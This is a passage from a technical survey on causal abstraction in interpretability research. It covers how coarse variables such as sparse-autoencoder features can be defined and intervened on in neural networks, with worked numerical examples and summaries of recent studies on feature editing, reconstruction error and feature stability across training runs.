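with Y_t equal to S_t plus noise. A history in which X was 1 one step ago and otherwise 0 gives S_t = 1. So does a history in which X was 2 two steps ago and otherwise 0, and both lead to the same distribution of Y_t. Holding X at x gives S_t = 2x, which agrees with the direct calculation. Observing a value of S_t and setting S_t to that value now also lead to the same prediction. Janzing and colleagues prove that every weighted sum of the Y's has a matching weighted sum of the X's with these properties.

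The same method works for the second system in the table, where 3W₁ + W₂ is a well-defined cause of the average of the Z's, although the average of the W's is not. In any linear system with a single outcome, a researcher can build a well-defined cause by weighting each component by its effect on that outcome. The macro-variable then depends on the outcome, and a second outcome will usually need different weights. Janzing and colleagues were dissatisfied that X and Y needed different weights. They show that the difference almost disappears for waves over a long time, so that changing one frequency in X affects only the same frequency in Y.

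### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations can connect unrelated models. Any two deterministic models can be restricted to one possible background condition each and no intervention except doing nothing, so that only one state ever occurs in each. If τ maps every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other, the second model is an exact transformation of the first, and the same holds in reverse. Their first remedy is the *uniform transformation*, which requires agreement for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions.

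This still leaves too much freedom in the choice of ω. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. The only interventions allowed are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Every allowed intervention leaves both variables at the chosen value, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. The match relies on an ω that maps "set X₁ to 0" to "set both to 0", while τ leaves every state unchanged.

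In a *τ-abstraction*, τ determines ω. To translate a detailed intervention, one takes all the detailed states that contain the chosen settings and applies τ to them. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the coarse intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no coarse counterpart. Beckers and Halpern also require every coarse state to correspond to some detailed state. Without this requirement, the coarse model could include a switch that is always on, with arbitrary behaviour defined for when it is off.

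A *strong abstraction* must also support every possible intervention on the coarse variables. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels with two coarse variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts differ by at most 2,500. An intervention can therefore set both counts together, but no intervention can set one and leave the other completely open, so the counts form a τ-abstraction but not a strong abstraction. The features F = n₁ + n₂, G = n₁ − n₂ and K = n₁ of the earlier two-neuron layer have the same defect, since K always equals (F + G)/2.

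Strong abstraction also covers every detailed intervention that has a coarse counterpart, whether or not a researcher intends to use it. Suppose the detailed variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, because the velocity and height could be anything, so the coarse counterpart is "do nothing". But doubling an object's mass while its velocity and height stay the same doubles both energies. The two energies are therefore not a strong abstraction, though they are a τ-abstraction if the only allowed interventions set all three detailed variables.

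In a *constructive abstraction*, each coarse variable also has a separate cluster of detailed variables. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the coarse model records only the number of yes votes in each group. One can intervene on a group by setting all its votes, but setting a single vote has no clear counterpart in the coarse model. They expect this kind of abstraction to be the most common in practice and conjecture that, apart from some technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive.

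Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, dispute the conjecture, partly with neural networks in mind. Their counterexamples are concepts that lie along rotated directions. For instance, F and G above are at right angles, and each depends on both neurons, so the neurons can't be divided into a separate cluster for each feature. Whether this refutes the conjecture depends on what counts as an intervention. Beckers and Halpern's definition only allows setting individual detailed variables. Fixing n₁ leaves both F and G undetermined, and fixing both neurons fixes both features. No allowed intervention sets F alone, so the abstraction isn't strong by that definition. The counterexample works only if interventions can also move the activations along a rotated direction, as researchers do when they edit features.

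### Grouping states by their effects

The definitions so far are tests for a coarse variable that somebody has already proposed. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, construct the variable from the effects. They put two detailed states of the cause in the same *causal class* if setting the system to either state gives every detailed outcome the same probability. They also group two detailed outcomes together if the two are equally likely under every intervention. The macro-cause records which class the state belongs to. Setting the macro-cause means putting the system in any state of the chosen class, and the choice of state doesn't change the effect because of how the classes are defined.

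In the second system in the table, this method would group pairs (W₁, W₂) with the same value of 3W₁ + W₂. In the first system, every pair (W₁, W₂) produces a different pair (Z₁, Z₂), so each class contains only one state. The researcher can merge states there only by considering less than the full outcome, such as the average of the Z's.

Chalupka and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulation of 100 neurons responding to images. If an image contains a horizontal bar, half of the neurons pulse together with probability 0.8. If it contains a vertical bar, the same neurons follow a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons do not respond to the images and have a rhythm of their own half of the time. The algorithm used 10,000 images and the recorded responses to estimate how likely each response was for each image, then grouped the images by these estimates. It recovered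 the four correct classes (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both, neither). The rhythm of the unrelated neurons did not affect the result, though it would have misled a method that grouped recordings by appearance.

Chalupka and colleagues then ask when one may use a still coarser variable. "Contains a horizontal bar" is a well-defined cause of the pulse, because the probability of a pulse given a horizontal bar is 0.8 with or without a vertical bar. "Contains a vertical bar" is not a well-defined cause, because the probability is 0.8 if the image also contains a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. They identify this as an ambiguous manipulation in Spirtes and Scheines's sense.

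The causal classes are the coarsest grouping that keeps all the information about effects, but they may not be coarse enough to be useful. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that a system's macro-variables may be hardly simpler than its micro-variables. They also find that almost none of the mathematically possible systems have valid causes coarser than the causal classes. When such causes do exist, as with the two bars, they are strong evidence of separate physical mechanisms.

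States can also be grouped by their causes. Englberger and Dhami show that merging values of B in a chain A → B → C generally leaves a valid chain in two cases. Either the merged values have the same effect on C, or they occur in the same proportions whatever the value of A. Zhu and colleagues' gas in equilibrium is an example of the second case, where the coarse model correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes A. An experimenter who sets B directly must reproduce the usual proportions, because the individual values may still differ in their effects on C.

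### From activations to the variables of an algorithm

Researchers often want to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm's variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues apply the theory in two steps. They first use an invertible function to re-express the activations in new coordinates, then group those coordinates into the algorithm's variables.

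Their example of the first step is a network that outputs 1 if both inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the pair (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20°, so each neuron depends on both inputs. On the input (0, 1), the activations are about (0.34, 0.94). To set the first input's coordinate to 1, one rotates the activations back to (0, 1), changes this to (1, 1), and rotates forward again to get (1.28, 0.60). Both neurons change, and the output goes from 0 to 1.

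This edit produces activations that depend on what the network would otherwise have computed, unlike an edit that sets a neuron to a constant. For example, on the input (0, 0), it gives (0.94, −0.34). Geiger and colleagues call such operations *interventionals* and identify the ones that behave like ordinary interventions. To behave this way, edits to different coordinates must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same coordinate must override the first. Edits to the coordinates of an invertible function meet both conditions.

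Once the coordinates are fixed, each edit has exactly one realisation because the other coordinates keep their values. But the realisation depends on what those other coordinates are. In the two-neuron layer that starts at (1, 1), F and G give an invertible description of the state, and so do F and n₂. Setting F to 4 gives (2, 2) in the first description and (3, 1) in the second, so the neuron B = ReLU(n₁ − n₂) in the next layer is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. A feature's effect therefore depends on the whole coordinate system, not just on the feature's own definition. Sparse autoencoders are not exactly invertible because of their reconstruction error, and Geiger and colleagues describe them as approximate transformations.

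The second step is a constructive abstraction. An *alignment* gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of coordinates and a function that converts their values into the variable's value. It ignores any leftover coordinates. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

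Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives four shapes and decides whether the first pair and the last pair either both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each comparison. They built a small network by hand in which four neurons of the first hidden layer correspond to the first comparison and the other four to the second. To interpret a set of hidden activations, they find an input that produces those activations and look up the algorithm's value on that input. The alignment would fail if two inputs produced the same activations but required different values.

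Interchange interventions then test the alignment. For the input "pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square", only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". For the input "square, pentagon, triangle, triangle", only the second pair matches. Copying the values of the four neurons for the second comparison from the second run into the first run should change the first run's answer to "true", and it does. The network and the algorithm agree on all such tests.

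One cannot tell from a trained network's weights whether it uses this algorithm, but Geiger and colleagues report learning a rotation of the hidden activations after which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Learned alignment maps have their own failure modes, however.

### Measuring how far a description fails

Few descriptions of trained networks are exactly right, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. A researcher chooses a measure of distance between coarse states, a probability distribution over the allowed interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. For each intervention, the researcher measures the distance between the coarse model's prediction and the summary of the detailed model's resulting state. The statistic combines these distances into one number.

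In one example from Geiger and colleagues, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the coarse model adds only their tens, in effect rounding both numbers down first. The coarse model turns 17 + 25 into 10 + 20 = 30, while the correct sum, 42, rounds down to 40. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is true for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the mean error is 4.5. Geiger and colleagues also mention an earlier definition that uses the largest error, which would be 10 here.

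The choice of interventions affects the result just as much. Suppose an experimenter always sets the average of the W's to 1 in the second system of the table. If W₂ = u, then W₁ = 2 − u and the average of the Z's is 3 − u. If u ranges from 0 to 2, a coarse model that always predicts 2 has a maximum error of 1, and a mean error of 0.5 if u is uniformly distributed. If the experimenter only uses values of u between 0.9 and 1.1, the maximum error is 0.1. If the experimenter only uses the even split, W₁ = W₂ = 1, the error is zero and the average of the W's appears to be a well-defined cause.

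For networks, the usual measure is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A worthless alignment can still score well above zero. Suppose a researcher studying the shape-matching network copies neurons that have no influence on its answer. The answer never changes, which is correct whenever the second pair has the same status (matching or not) in both runs. If each shape is equally likely to be any of three, a pair matches with probability 1/3, so the two runs agree with probability 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, and the worthless alignment scores about 56 per cent.

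### The choice of allowed interventions

Under all these definitions, whether a coarse model passes can depend on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern point out that allowing few interventions puts few constraints on the coarse model. In the extreme case where the only intervention is to choose the network's input, any algorithm with the correct outputs is consistent with the network, even if their internal computations differ.

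Another of Geiger and colleagues' examples shows how much this can conceal. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with three hidden neurons:

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),
Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The output is half their sum. Geiger and colleagues simplify this algorithm by dropping Y₃, merging Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable, and reducing that variable's values to two: yes if x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and no otherwise. The simplified algorithm outputs x₁ for yes and x₂ for no.

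This is correct for every input, but it fails if one intervenes on the comparison. On the input (1, 2), the comparison gives no, and both the network and the algorithm output 2. If one changes the no to yes, the algorithm outputs x₁, which is 1. To make the same change in the network, one can copy Y₁ and Y₂ from a run in which x₁ is larger.

| Source of Y₁ and Y₂ | (Y₁, Y₂) | Network's output on (1, 2) | Algorithm's output |
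|---|---|---|---|
| Input (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 2.5 | 1 |
| Input (6, 1) | (5, 0) | 4 | 1 |

Both copies count as "yes" in the algorithm, but they have different effects, and neither gives the predicted output. The network uses the *size* of the difference, which the yes-or-no variable leaves out. Tests that only vary the input would never reveal this.

A longer list allows a stronger claim but is harder to satisfy. The shape-matching network passed interchange tests on both of its comparisons, separately and together, which is much better evidence than correct answers alone. But the alignment gives a meaning only to hidden activations that some input produces. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs, so the four neurons for each comparison can take at most 81 of their infinitely many possible sets of activations. The agreement between network and algorithm does not cover edits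 that put those neurons in any other state.

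## One sparse-autoencoder feature and the neuron changes that could set it

An SAE feature is a single number calculated from a whole activation vector, so a request to change it leaves most of the vector unspecified. With z_j = ReLU(e_j · h + b_j), setting feature *j* to a positive value c requires an activation vector with

e_j · h = c − b_j.

This is one linear equation in *m* unknowns, so its solutions form a hyperplane of *m* − 1 dimensions. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 coordinates, so the hyperplane has 2,303 dimensions. Switching the feature off is even less constrained, because any vector h that satisfies e_j · h ≤ −b_j works.

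Some feature values are impossible to set because no activation vector produces them. A ReLU feature, for example, can't be negative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses SAEs with a JumpReLU, which outputs zero until its input passes a learned threshold, so their features also can't take positive values below that threshold.

### Three ways to switch off one feature

In a small example, a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative, and its current activations are h = (2, 1). Feature A has the encoder direction (1, 0), feature B has (0.6, 0.8), and neither has a threshold above zero. Both features therefore have the value 2. The later layers compute h₁ + 2h₂, so the output is 4. A researcher wants to set A to 0.

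| How A reaches 0 | New h | Value of B | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 2 along A's direction | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 2 | −2 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at 2 | (0, 2.5) | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| Copy the state from an ordinary input where A is 0 | (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The researcher who subtracts along A's direction will conclude that A raises the output, and the one who holds B constant will conclude that A lowers it. Both ran the experiment correctly. The first edit also lowered B, because B's encoder direction overlaps with A's. The second kept B at 2, but only by raising the second neuron from 1 to 2.5. The third put the layer in a state that really occurs, but that state differs from the original one in more than A.

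### Conventions for editing

Since the feature's value does not determine the vector, every experiment needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rule adds the missing amount along the feature's decoder direction:

h′ = h + (c − z_j) d_j.

Everything else in h stays the same, including the reconstruction error ε. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines several common edits in this form. Zero-ablation sets c to 0, mean-ablation sets it to a reference average, and patching takes its value from another prompt. Steering adds a fixed multiple of d_j regardless of the feature's current value.

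The other main rule edits the feature's value and puts the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation vector:

h′ = h − ε + (c − z_j) d_j.

Direct decoding removes the reconstruction error as well as making the edit, so the activations change even when the feature is set to the value c it already has. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which edits features of an image model, rejects direct decoding for this reason. Its rule instead moves the activation vector along the decoder direction, and multiplying the feature by 1 leaves the vector unchanged. The rule can also push a feature's contribution below zero, which changes the activations by a definite amount even though the feature itself can't take a negative value.

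Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use the plain reconstruction as the baseline instead. They run the rest of the network on it and on the reconstruction without the feature, then compare the outputs. Both runs lack the reconstruction error ε, so the comparison isolates the feature's contribution.

The baseline matters in the two-neuron example. If the SAE writes each feature along the same direction as it reads it, its reconstruction of (2, 1) is 2·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 1.6). This is a poor reconstruction, and it gives an output of 6.4. Without A, the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the output is 4.4. Removing A therefore seems to *raise* the output by 0.4 when compared with the original output of 4, but lowers it by 2 when compared with the full reconstruction's output of 6.4. Subtracting A's contribution from h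 also lowers the output by 2.

That agreement depends on the later layers being linear. If a later neuron computed ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 3), the same subtraction would lower its output by 1 starting from h and by 2 starting from the reconstruction. Hoang and colleagues' comparison therefore isolates the feature's effect, but in a network running on reconstructed activations.

Clamping a feature means holding it at one constant on every token (a word or word fragment). This is the closest match to do(X = x). Under either rule, clamping changes different tokens' activations by different amounts. For example, clamping to 5 adds 5d_j where the feature was off and nothing where it was already 5. Steering by 5d_j adds the same vector at every token, so the feature's values differ between tokens as much as before.

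Researchers must also choose where to edit, because a feature has a separate value at each token. Guo and colleagues steer at the last token of the prompt but ablate at every token after the first. *From Activation to Intervention* edits the smallest set of image patches that accounts for at least 80 per cent of the feature's total value, with a minimum of four.

Even the current value z_j is partly a matter of choice. With an overcomplete dictionary, several sets of feature values can reconstruct the same vector about equally well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They kept the model, the dictionary and a group of features fixed and recalculated the values by least squares, using only features active in the encoder's output and without increasing the reconstruction error.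 Then they patched the group's values from one sentence into another to see whether the model switched between "is" and "are".

On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, patches built from the encoder's values switched the model's preference 175 times. Patches built from the recalculated values, rescaled to the same total length, missed 11 of those switches and produced one on another input. When Zhang and colleagues instead rescaled each patch to change the model's next-word probabilities as much as the encoder's patch did, all the switches matched, and the average difference in effect fell from 0.181 to 0.021 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities).

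Most of the conclusions therefore held with the new values, but the exceptions show that "the same length" and "the same strength" are different standards. Neither standard is best in every case. On 24 sentences that tested "himself" against "herself", matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. Matching the overall change in probabilities also requires running the model on the input being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic.

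### When the choice makes no difference

Let f(h) be the outcome that the later layers compute. Every realisation of do(z_j = c) gives the same outcome, for each positive c, exactly when f is constant on each of the feature's hyperplanes. The later computation must then depend on h only through the encoder direction:

f(h) = g(e_j · h) for some function g.

If the later layers are linear, with f(h) = w · h, then w must be a multiple of e_j, which is again Tsao and colleagues' proportional aggregation.

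In the example, w is (1, 2) and A's encoder direction is (1, 0), so the condition fails. If the output were 3h₁, all three edits in the table would lower it by 6. Switching a feature off requires a stricter condition, because negative values of h₁ also count as "off". All realisations of "off" would agree only if the output did not depend on how negative h₁ was, as with 3·ReLU(h₁).

Real networks aren't linear, but for a small displacement δ the outcome changes by approximately δ · ∇f(h), where the gradient ∇f lists how sensitive the outcome is to each coordinate. Any displacement that raises e_j · h by r has the form

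δ = r e_j/‖e_j‖² + u, with e_j · u = 0,

so its effect is approximately

r (e_j · ∇f)/‖e_j‖² + u · ∇f.

All realisations share the first term. The second depends on which realisation the researcher picks, and it is zero for every u only if the gradient is parallel to the encoder direction. For feature A, the shared term is −2, and the second term is 0, +3 and −4 for the three edits in the table. An output that depends on many features will rarely have a gradient parallel to the encoder direction of any one of them.

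Once a convention fixes δ, the gradient is a good guide to the effect. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of single-feature ablations in four pairs of models and SAEs. The gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of the ablations that had any effect. A linear probe, which regresses the output on the feature's value across ordinary prompts, was right in only 17 to 35 per cent of them.

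On one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a method based on ordinary activations ranked one feature first, but ablating it barely changed Gemma-2-9B's probability for "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the displacement was only a quarter as long. A long displacement can have little effect if it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

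Guo and colleagues also prove that ordinary activations alone generally can't determine the effect of an edit. Two networks can give the same outputs in every observed state and still respond differently to a change that doesn't match the difference between any two observed states. Having the network's weights solves this problem because the gradient can then be computed in any direction, but the gradient is only a local approximation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that the simplest gradient estimate understated effects in early layers, so they summed gradients over ten steps between the old and new values.

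In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) define the *behavioural null-space* as the set of all displacements that leave the later computation's result unchanged when applied to any state in a chosen set. If the differences between a feature edit's allowed realisations all belong to this space, the edit is well-defined for that result. Allowing fewer realisations makes this condition easier to meet. Grant and colleagues add that a displacement with no effect on the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, so an edit that is well-defined for the model's answer can be ambiguous for the steps that lead to it.

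### Reading the feature back

One can check an edit by running the encoder on the new activations. After an edit along d_j, the number that feature *k*'s encoder computes before the ReLU has changed by

(c − z_j)(e_k · d_j).

The edited feature's reading changes by the requested amount only if e_j · d_j = 1. If the product is 0.8, ablating a feature with a value of 10 leaves it at 2. Any other feature whose encoder direction overlaps with d_j may also change, as B did when it fell from 2 to 0.8.

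Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured how closely encoder and decoder directions align in public SAEs. On Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine between them (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, it is well below the Gemma figures. The requested value can still come back when the cosine is below 1, since a longer encoder vector can bring the dot product of the two vectors up to 1. But at a cosine of 0.8, 36 per cent of the decoder direction's squared length is perpendicular to the encoder direction, and at 0.55 the share is 70 per cent. The perpendicular part of the edit does not change the feature's value, though later layers may respond to it.

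Liu and Deng therefore define a feature as a pair of directions, one for reading and one for writing. Zeroing a feature subtracts what it writes, so it tests claims about the decoder direction but not claims about what activates the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), which uses a toy model with known features, points out that a learned feature's decoder direction can match a true feature even if its encoder never activates when the true feature is present. Ablating the learned feature on those inputs would then do nothing, although adding its decoder direction might have the expected effect.

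Substituting the edited reconstruction can fail to set a feature to the requested value even when each feature's encoder and decoder directions are identical. In the two-neuron example, the reconstruction without A was (1.2, 1.6). Feature A has a value of 1.2 there because B's decoder direction has a component along A's encoder direction. A is therefore 0 in the coarse model but 1.2 in the edited network, so causal consistency fails for A itself, regardless of its effects.

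A related problem is that the result of successive edits can depend on their order. Suppose a researcher wants A at 0 and B at 2, and re-reads the features before each step. Setting A first gives (0, 1), where B is 0.8. Adding 1.2 along B's direction then gives (0.72, 1.96), which raises A to 0.72 and makes the output 4.64. In the reverse order, B already has the right value, so the only change is setting A, which gives (0, 1) and an output of 2.

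These edits therefore fail the order test that Geiger and colleagues set for ordinary interventions. Calculating both displacements from the original readings makes the order irrelevant but leaves B at 0.8. Solving for both values at once gives (0, 2.5).

When an experiment uses SAEs at several layers, replacing activations with an earlier SAE's reconstruction can make the inputs to later SAEs drift away from the activations they were trained on. *ReSAE* (2026) reduces this drift by using a fitted linear formula to predict a later layer's activations from the previous reconstruction, subtracting that prediction, and applying the later SAE to the remainder.

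### More features than dimensions

As the features F, G and K showed earlier, an overcomplete dictionary can make it impossible to change one feature and hold all the others constant. The present example meets the same limit if it gains a third feature, C, with the encoder direction (0, 1) and so a value of 1. Before any ReLU, the three readings always satisfy

B = 0.6A + 0.8C.

If B is 2 and C is 1, A must be 2. In general, *p* readings of *m* coordinates can vary in at most *m* independent ways. The SAEs that Li and Subramani used on Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 features for 2,304 coordinates. Marks and colleagues used 64 features per coordinate.

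The ReLU loosens this limit, since a feature that is off only has to stay below its threshold. Li and Subramani chose SAEs with about 100 features active on a typical token. Changing one of these and holding the other 99 constant means satisfying 100 equations, which is possible with 2,304 coordinates if the encoder directions are independent. That would leave 2,204 dimensions free, although about 16,284 inactive features also have to stay off, and a large change may activate some of them. Holding everything else constant is thus too strict a requirement if it covers the whole dictionary, and it can still be ambiguous if it covers only the active features.

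Marks and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the feature values z_k and the error ε as variables of the network itself. An added equation, h = Σ_k z_k d_k + b + ε, computes the activation vector from them, and each z_k can take any value independently of the others. In this enlarged model, do(z_j = c) has exactly one realisation.

The added equation produces that uniqueness. After A is set to 0, the enlarged model still lists B as 2, but the encoder would now give 0.8. The later layers receive only the sum, so they can't respond to the listed values separately. If the decoder directions in the example equal the encoder directions, raising A by 0.6, raising C by 0.8 and lowering B by 1 leaves h unchanged. To first order, the effect of a unit of B must therefore equal 0.6 times the effect of a unit of A plus 0.8 times the effect of a unit of C, so only two of the three effects are independent.

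A causal claim about SAE features therefore needs a restricted list of interventions. The list might allow changing h along one decoder direction at a time and leaving the rest of h unchanged, setting a few features jointly when their encoder directions are independent, or copying whole states from real inputs. In the example, each kind of intervention would give a different answer about A.

### What the reconstruction error carries

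Editing along the decoder direction leaves ε unchanged, and ε can be large. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the SAEs did not explain 6 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations after the first layer and 53 per cent at layer 22. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that running a model on reconstructed activations can reduce its performance as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10 per cent.

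Marks and colleagues tested the error's causal role in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on the task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They treated the error at each site as another component that could contribute to the answer. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model. Removing the errors at the outputs of attention and the MLP (the block of neurons in each transformer layer) did less damage. *RelP* (2025) reports the same pattern using a different method for finding important components. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), the error is often among the most important contributors to the outcome in such analyses.

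The size of ε does not reliably predict how much omitting it changes the output. In the example, errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) have the same length, but omitting the first changes the output by 0.5 and omitting the second changes it by 1. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out more generally that SAEs with equal reconstruction error can preserve different linear readouts. It adds a term to the SAE's training objective to protect chosen readouts.

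*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error ε into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a nonlinear remainder. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error with less linear structure than general-purpose SAEs did, which suggests that the general-purpose error contains features that a different dictionary could have represented.

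Some of the error ε may be part of the studied feature's own contribution. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* describes *shrinkage*, in which a penalty on feature values tends to make an SAE underestimate them. Suppose a feature's true contribution is 2d_j and the SAE assigns it a value of 1.6. Ablating the feature along its decoder direction removes 1.6d_j and leaves 0.4d_j in ε. Substituting the edited reconstruction for the original activation removes that remainder along with the rest of ε.

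The error also varies from input to input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) replaces a model's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a block's output from its input, and adds the errors back. The resulting model behaves identically to the original, but only on the input that supplied the errors. Holding ε constant during an edit is therefore also part of the convention, because an ordinary input on which the feature had the new value would generally have a different ε.

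### Circuits of neurons and circuits of features

A decoder direction usually has non-zero entries for many neurons, so editing one feature changes all of those neurons. Features also share neurons. In the example, A's direction involves the first neuron and B's involves both. These overlapping features can't form a constructive abstraction in the original coordinates because they don't have separate clusters of neurons. Geiger and colleagues' invertible change of coordinates can't give every feature in the dictionary its own coordinate either, since a layer of *m* neurons has only *m* independent coordinates.

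Researchers could instead intervene on neurons directly. "Set these 50 neurons to zero" fully specifies the change and involves no reconstruction error or re-encoding. The standard objection is that neurons are too numerous and too mixed in meaning to explain anything. Marks and colleagues supported this objection by comparing *circuits*, the small sets of components that account for a behaviour. They set every component outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance on verb agreement remained. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of it, whereas about 1,500 neurons preserved only half.

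However, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate axis, including axes of the residual stream and of MLP outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the activations inside the MLP blocks, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. On the same kind of task in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Scoring each neuron's importance more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAE features at MLP outputs, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the model's performance almost perfectly.

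Li and Subramani compared feature circuits with neuron circuits across six tasks in Gemma-2-2B. The feature circuits were about a tenth of the size, with an average of 226 features against 2,242 neurons, but otherwise performed similarly. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. The difference averaged 28.3 per cent of the original accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7 per cent for neuron circuits.

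Features thus gave a shorter description here but no more specific control. The count somewhat overstates how much shorter the description is, since a single feature can write to all 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream. Li and Subramani also held the SAE errors constant while they ablated features, so the model could still use any information in those errors.

Researchers who intervene on groups of neurons still need a convention for how to change them. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a common factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the groups' labels. "The activity of the Texas group" is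 again a macro-variable, since many combinations of neuron activations could realise the same value, and using a common factor selects one of them. They steered only one neuron by itself, from the "say a capital" group, which required no such choice. Changing that neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

"Off" is ambiguous for neurons too, because zero may not be a neutral value. Li and Subramani repeated their neuron experiments in five models, replacing activations with averages instead of zeros. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from the two kinds of replacement had a correlation of 0.86 for circuits found with one scoring method and 0.80 for circuits found with another. With averages, the mean difference in accuracy drop between ablating a task's own circuit and ablating other tasks' circuits grew from 29.4 to 36.1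 percentage points for the first scoring method, and from 26.8 to 30.7 for the second.

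## Different autoencoders, different features

The edits described so far all use features from one SAE. Researchers who train a second SAE on the same activations will get a different dictionary, which may have no feature matching the one they edited.

A dictionary is non-unique if other training runs that do equally well on the training objective produce different features. This problem is separate from the ambiguity of an edit within one dictionary. There would still be three ways to switch off feature A even if every run produced the same dictionary. If the dictionaries differed, "subtract this feature's contribution from every token" would still specify a single change to the activations, but researchers would have less reason to treat the result as a fact about the network rather than about one SAE.

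### The same data with another random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature with exactly one feature in the other SAE and maximizes the average cosine similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

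The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

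In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. They count a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. The proportions of stable and unstable features depend on how the SAE limits the number of active features. TopK SAEs, for instance, keep only the k largest feature values on each token.

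| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a charge on feature values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
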